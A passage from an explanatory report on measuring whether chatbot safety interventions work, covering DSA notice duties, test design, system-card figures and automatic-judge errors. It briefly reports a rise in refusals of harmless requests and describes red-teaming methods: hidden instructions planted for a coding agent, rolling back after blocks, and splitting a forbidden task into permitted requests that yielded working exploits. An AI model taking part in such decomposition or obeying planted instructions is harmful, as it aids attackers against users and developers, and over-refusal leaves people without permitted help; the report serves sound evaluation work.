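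The company must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or contract term involved, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The duty applies only if the company has the user's contact details, and it doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising. The Act's preamble also mentions "shadow banning", in which a platform limits who can see someone's posts without telling them, so a social network can't avoid the duty by keeping a restriction secret.

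Article 17 doesn't mention chatbots, and its wording fits most interventions on their answers poorly. A chatbot company that stores conversations and uploaded files could count as a hosting service, at least for those files. But Article 17 covers only restrictions on information that the user provided, and a masked phone number or a steered sentence is in text the model wrote. Suspending an account because of what someone typed or uploaded fits the wording much better. If courts read the Act this way, a chatbot company would have to explain such a suspension to the user, but Article 17 would not require it to disclose that it had deliberately weakened an answer.

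## Testing whether the intervention works

A developer has to run the same prompts with the intervention on and off to find out whether it prevents harm overall and how many useful answers it spoils. A user who sees a notice learns only what happened to one answer.

### Setting up the comparison

Before seeing any results, the developer should decide whether to score turns, conversations or whole tasks, because this choice can reverse the conclusion. For every test prompt, the system then logs the raw draft, the detector's verdict, the action taken and the text the user saw.

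Suppose the hotel tests its phone-number filter on 1,000 guest messages, and 40 of the assistant's draft replies contain a staff number. The detector flags 38 of them and the filter masks the digits, but three of those 38 also spell the number out in words. Someone who checked only the detector's verdicts would count two leaks, even though five of the replies that guests saw contained a staff number.

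Comparing outputs with and without the intervention is easy for a filter that edits or blocks a finished draft, since the draft is what the user would have seen without the filter. Other interventions take more work to compare this way.

| What the intervention acts on | Events the system can log | How to get the result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, steered the same way | None | Generate the answer again with steering off |
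| Selected tokens | Each token it blocks or edits | Generate the answer again with steering off |
| A span | The original words, their position and the replacement | Keep the draft |
| A response | Every draft and verdict, and the point where the text stopped | Keep the first draft, and let the model finish it out of the user's sight |
| A session or account | The flags that led to the restriction, and any later attempts | Run similar test sessions with the restriction off |

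A system that silently steers every token treats every reply alike, so it produces no distinct interventions to count. An analyst couldn't tell from the logs whether the steering had prevented a hundred harmful answers or none.

Another reason restrictions on sessions are hard to test is that people change what they write after a block. Replaying their old messages would not show those changes, so the test needs real or simulated users who can react.

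Two runs of the same prompt can also differ by chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies how the model's answers and the judge's scores vary between runs of the same jailbreak test. A developer should therefore run each prompt several times and count the prompts whose result changed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared the same attacks with and without its measuring method to check whether the method affected jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 20.7 percent of the time without the method and 17.7 percent with it; 22 attacks succeeded only without it and 13 only with it. If the method had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18 percent of the time, so the three-point drop is weak evidence of a real effect.

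### How the unit changes the result

People who use a model for long tasks need to know what share of conversations a classifier interrupts, and they can't work that out from the share of turns it stops. Suppose it stops 1 percent of turns, and every conversation has 30 turns. If the stops are independent, a conversation has a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing at least one. The share of conversations interrupted could be as low as 1 percent if the same few conversations get all the stops, and it is 30 percent if no conversation gets more than one.

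The system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which Anthropic used an automated attacker to hide malicious instructions in material a coding agent reads. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, first without the company's additional safeguards and then with them.

| Model | Successful attempts, off | Successful attempts, on | Scenarios with a success, off | Scenarios with a success, on |
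|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking | 45.26 percent | 8.70 percent | 40 | 40 |
| Opus 4.8, with extended thinking | 7.03 percent | 2.09 percent | 23 | 15 |
| Mythos 5, with extended thinking | 0.45 percent | 0.41 percent | 8 | 11 |

For Sonnet 4.6, the safeguards cut the attacker's success rate by about four-fifths, to 8.7 percent per attempt, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. At that rate it would need about a dozen tries on average, and it had 200. The safeguards therefore protect well against an attacker who gets one try, but very little if the attacker gets hundreds. Anthropic considers 200 attempts generous to the attacker, since repeated attempts make detection more likely.

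The two scores for Mythos 5 move in opposite directions. The number of broken scenarios rose because some went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which is enough to count as broken. Anthropic found that this increase could easily be chance. When successes are this rare, the number of broken scenarios depends heavily on single lucky attempts.

A test can also be too small to support its conclusion. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, 300 independent tests will still produce no failures about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So 300 tests without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1 percent, which could still mean up to 100 harmful answers in 10,000 dangerous requests. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Thirty prompts reworded ten ways each don't count as 300 independent tests, because a filter that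 handles one wording will often handle the others.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that 75 successful attacks out of 150 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 42 to 58 percent, so a ten-point change from an intervention could easily go unnoticed in a test of that size.

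### The bare model and the deployed system

Anthropic ran some of the tests in the system card on Mythos 5 without safeguards and others on Fable 5 as users would get it. It tested malicious coding and computer use only on Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that testing Fable 5 would "conflate" the safeguards with the model's own response, because classifiers might block or reroute a request before it reached the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called leaving Fable 5 out of these tests a methodological mistake, because he thinks the product's safety in practice is what matters.

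Results with and without safeguards are both useful. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.25 percent of malicious requests in the coding test, leaving roughly one in ten for the safeguards to catch. This result shows what would happen if the safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how many of those requests they would catch, which someone choosing a product needs to know. Anthropic could have provided that number by also running the same requests on Fable 5 and reporting every block and switch of model separately.

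Such a comparison should change only one thing at a time. On general harmful requests, Mythos 5 gave a harmless answer 97.09 percent of the time and Fable 5 96.94 percent, a difference within the margin of error. In Anthropic's chat app, which also gives the model standing instructions, Fable 5 reached 98.51 percent. The improvement came with those instructions, though someone who compared only the first and last figures might credit the classifiers. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.01 to 0.49 percent.

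### Fable 5 with its safeguards on

Anthropic also tested the deployed system for misuse. An investigator model, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, tried to get harmful help from Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Each target ran behind the misuse classifiers in use in early June 2026. The investigator ran about 440 investigations per target, each limited to 50 actions, and most contained several conversations.

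Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than the other models overall. But requests to it fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the transcripts, so the score reflects two models and a set of classifiers, and doesn't show how much each contributed. The fallback rate also doesn't measure false positives, because the investigator was trying to cause harm throughout.

Anthropic reported the percentage of turns, branches and investigations in which the classifiers blocked something. The investigator could create a new branch by returning to an earlier point in a conversation and continuing differently. If an investigation has three branches of ten turns each and the classifiers block one turn, the block rate is 3 percent of turns, 33 percent of branches and 100 percent of investigations. These rates don't measure whether the investigator succeeded, so the misuse scores have to accompany them.

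Being able to rewind a conversation after a block also makes an attacker stronger. Human testers in Anthropic's reward programme could not do this, and they had no direct programmatic access to automate their attacks. About 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, produced two successes, each limited to a single task. A private programme received 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, none of which succeeded.

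Anthropic's automated tester had up to 400 turns and could roll back or reset after a block. It completed 5 percent of a set of short cyberattack tasks on Fable 5, compared with 73 percent on Opus 4.7 and 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with those models' default safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Fable 5 is more capable than those models, so its low score reflects refusals and blocks rather than a lack of skill. Every test of a safeguard needs to check that the model can do the tasks, because a model that can't will seem safe even if the safeguard doesn't work.

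The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a method that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but it could not reliably get a complete one before Fable 5's release. The safeguards had therefore failed on the first day if scored on single answers, but had not yet failed reliably if scored on complete tasks.

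Anthropic tested the later Fable 5.1 with its safeguards and fallback on, running about 720 investigations per model. Fallback made several scores slightly worse because the replacement models were more willing to do some of the things the audit looks for. They were also less capable of giving dangerous help, but at such low scores the audit mostly measures willingness. A deployed system can therefore score worse than the model alone even if it is safer.

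### Scoring what remains of an answer

Many interventions leave an answer that is neither fully harmful nor fully harmless. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes Cai and colleagues' proposal to score separately whether the answer violated a safeguard, whether it had enough substance to be useful, and whether its harmful content was accurate. Accuracy matters because instructions that sound confident but don't work do less damage than correct ones.

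A tester can measure partial leakage by splitting the harmful request into weighted questions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a method called JADES that does this. Suppose the tester gives half the weight to step six of the dangerous ten-step procedure and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The leakage score is then 0.5 if redaction removes only step six and 0.94 if it removes only step two.

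Adding up weights can mislead when a procedure is useless without one step, or when a reader can supply the missing step. The tester should therefore also ask an expert or a capable model to fill the gap in the redacted answer. If the expert or model succeeds, the redaction does not stop readers of similar ability, and the score should be 1.

Usefulness and coherence need to be measured on harmless requests, since that is where an intervention does its damage. Reviewers can read the draft and the displayed version and judge whether a user could complete the task with each. They should score coherence separately. The umbrella reply with a {PHONE} label is still useful despite the obvious gap, but the version with two wrong digits in the phone number isn't useful, even though it reads perfectly.

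### Where automatic judges go wrong

Most tests use a language model or classifier to judge which answers are harmful, because human reviewers are expensive. Beyer and colleagues recommend that the judge read each answer in full, since answer length affects how often attacks appear to succeed. If an intervention cuts answers short, the judge needs to score the complete draft to determine whether the model would have given a harmful answer, and separately score the displayed fragment to determine whether harmful text still got through.

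Fragments can cause errors in both directions. *ECHO* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no judge tends to count an answer as a successful attack once it begins to engage with the request, while a judge with a detailed rubric gives the answer a low score if it lacks usable detail. The test in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) classifies every answer under 300 characters as safe without sending it to a judge, so it would pass the 89-character umbrella reply even though that reply contains Dana Reyes's number.

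A stop notice can also mislead a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests judges on answers with added text that resembles a refusal, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent. If a product shows half a harmful answer and then an apology, the judge may record a refusal. Testers should remove the notice before the judge scores the fragment.

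Judges can also make the opposite mistake and score a refusal as harmful. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, a judge did not mark a plain refusal to write a sexist email as a refusal. It then rated the reply as highly convincing and specific, which resulted in a harm score of 0.875 out of 1. In the same study, 12.6 percent of the harmful items scored exactly 0.5, the cut-off between success and failure, so a slightly different cut-off would have reclassified all of them.

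*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured the problem on a larger scale. Its researchers attacked four open models in five ways and kept only the answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 harmful, even counting partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. On a balanced set of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

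These were unusually difficult cases, because every answer had already convinced one judge. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed. It does show how repeated attempts can inflate an attack's measured success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who gets 300 harmless answers still has about a 95 percent chance of at least one false success. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for such errors and the lowest afterwards.

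A judge's errors are most misleading when the intervention changes how often they occur. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful answers whether the intervention is on or off, and the judge correctly flags all 100. With the intervention off, the judge also wrongly flags 20 percent of the 900 harmless answers, so it reports 280 harmful ones. With the intervention on, the harmless answers look more like standard refusals, so the judge wrongly flags only 2 percent of them and reports 118. The reported harm falls by more than half even though the actual harm is unchanged. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million answers and found that the gap between them varied by up to 24 percent from model to model, so an error of this kind is plausible.

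One recommendation is to check about 100 examples by hand for every new attack or defence. A developer comparing outputs with an intervention on and off should check 100 from each condition, including some that the judge called harmless. Developers who redact need this check most, because research on judges has concentrated on whole answers and gives little guidance on how judges treat a label such as {PHONE}.

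### Warning signs in a safety report

The easiest reporting fault to spot is a block rate given without its unit. Another fault is a detection rate given with too little detail about timing, such as the 407 of 410 attack episodes flagged in Fable 5's tests.

Low attack success may also mean that the attacker was weak. *ADVERSA* (2026) used one language model to attack others over several rounds. The attacking model refused to write three of the ten attacks planned for Google's Gemini, so Gemini's break rate was not comparable with those of the other models. Readers can judge an attacker's strength by checking how many attempts it made, whether it could go back after being blocked, and whether it ever refused to write an attack.

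A test can also miss a failure because of how it defines success. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that one of them was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A test that judged each request separately would find no violations, even though Fable 5.1 contributed to four exploits. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but it reports no test of a weaker model working alone.

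Scores from different versions of a test can't be compared directly. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the tasks and the grader in its automated attack test, then reran the test on Fable 5 and two other models. Without the rerun, readers couldn't have told whether a difference in scores came from the safeguards or the test. A perfect score can also mislead. Fable 5.1's classifiers got one on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, so that test can no longer detect an improvement, and it shows little about attacks unlike its examples.

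A good report also states what its tests leave out. Anthropic lists blind spots in its audit of Fable 5.1, including very long conversations and languages other than English. Because of the first gap, the audit could easily miss harm that builds over many turns. When a report has no such list, the evaluators probably didn't look for gaps.

Readers should also check whether a reported fall in attack success comes with a measure of needless refusals, which Beyer and colleagues found that researchers report consistently for few defences. Readers can judge only what the company publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was but did not test the models. To verify the results, outsiders would need the prompts, the scoring rules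 and a way to run the system with the intervention off.
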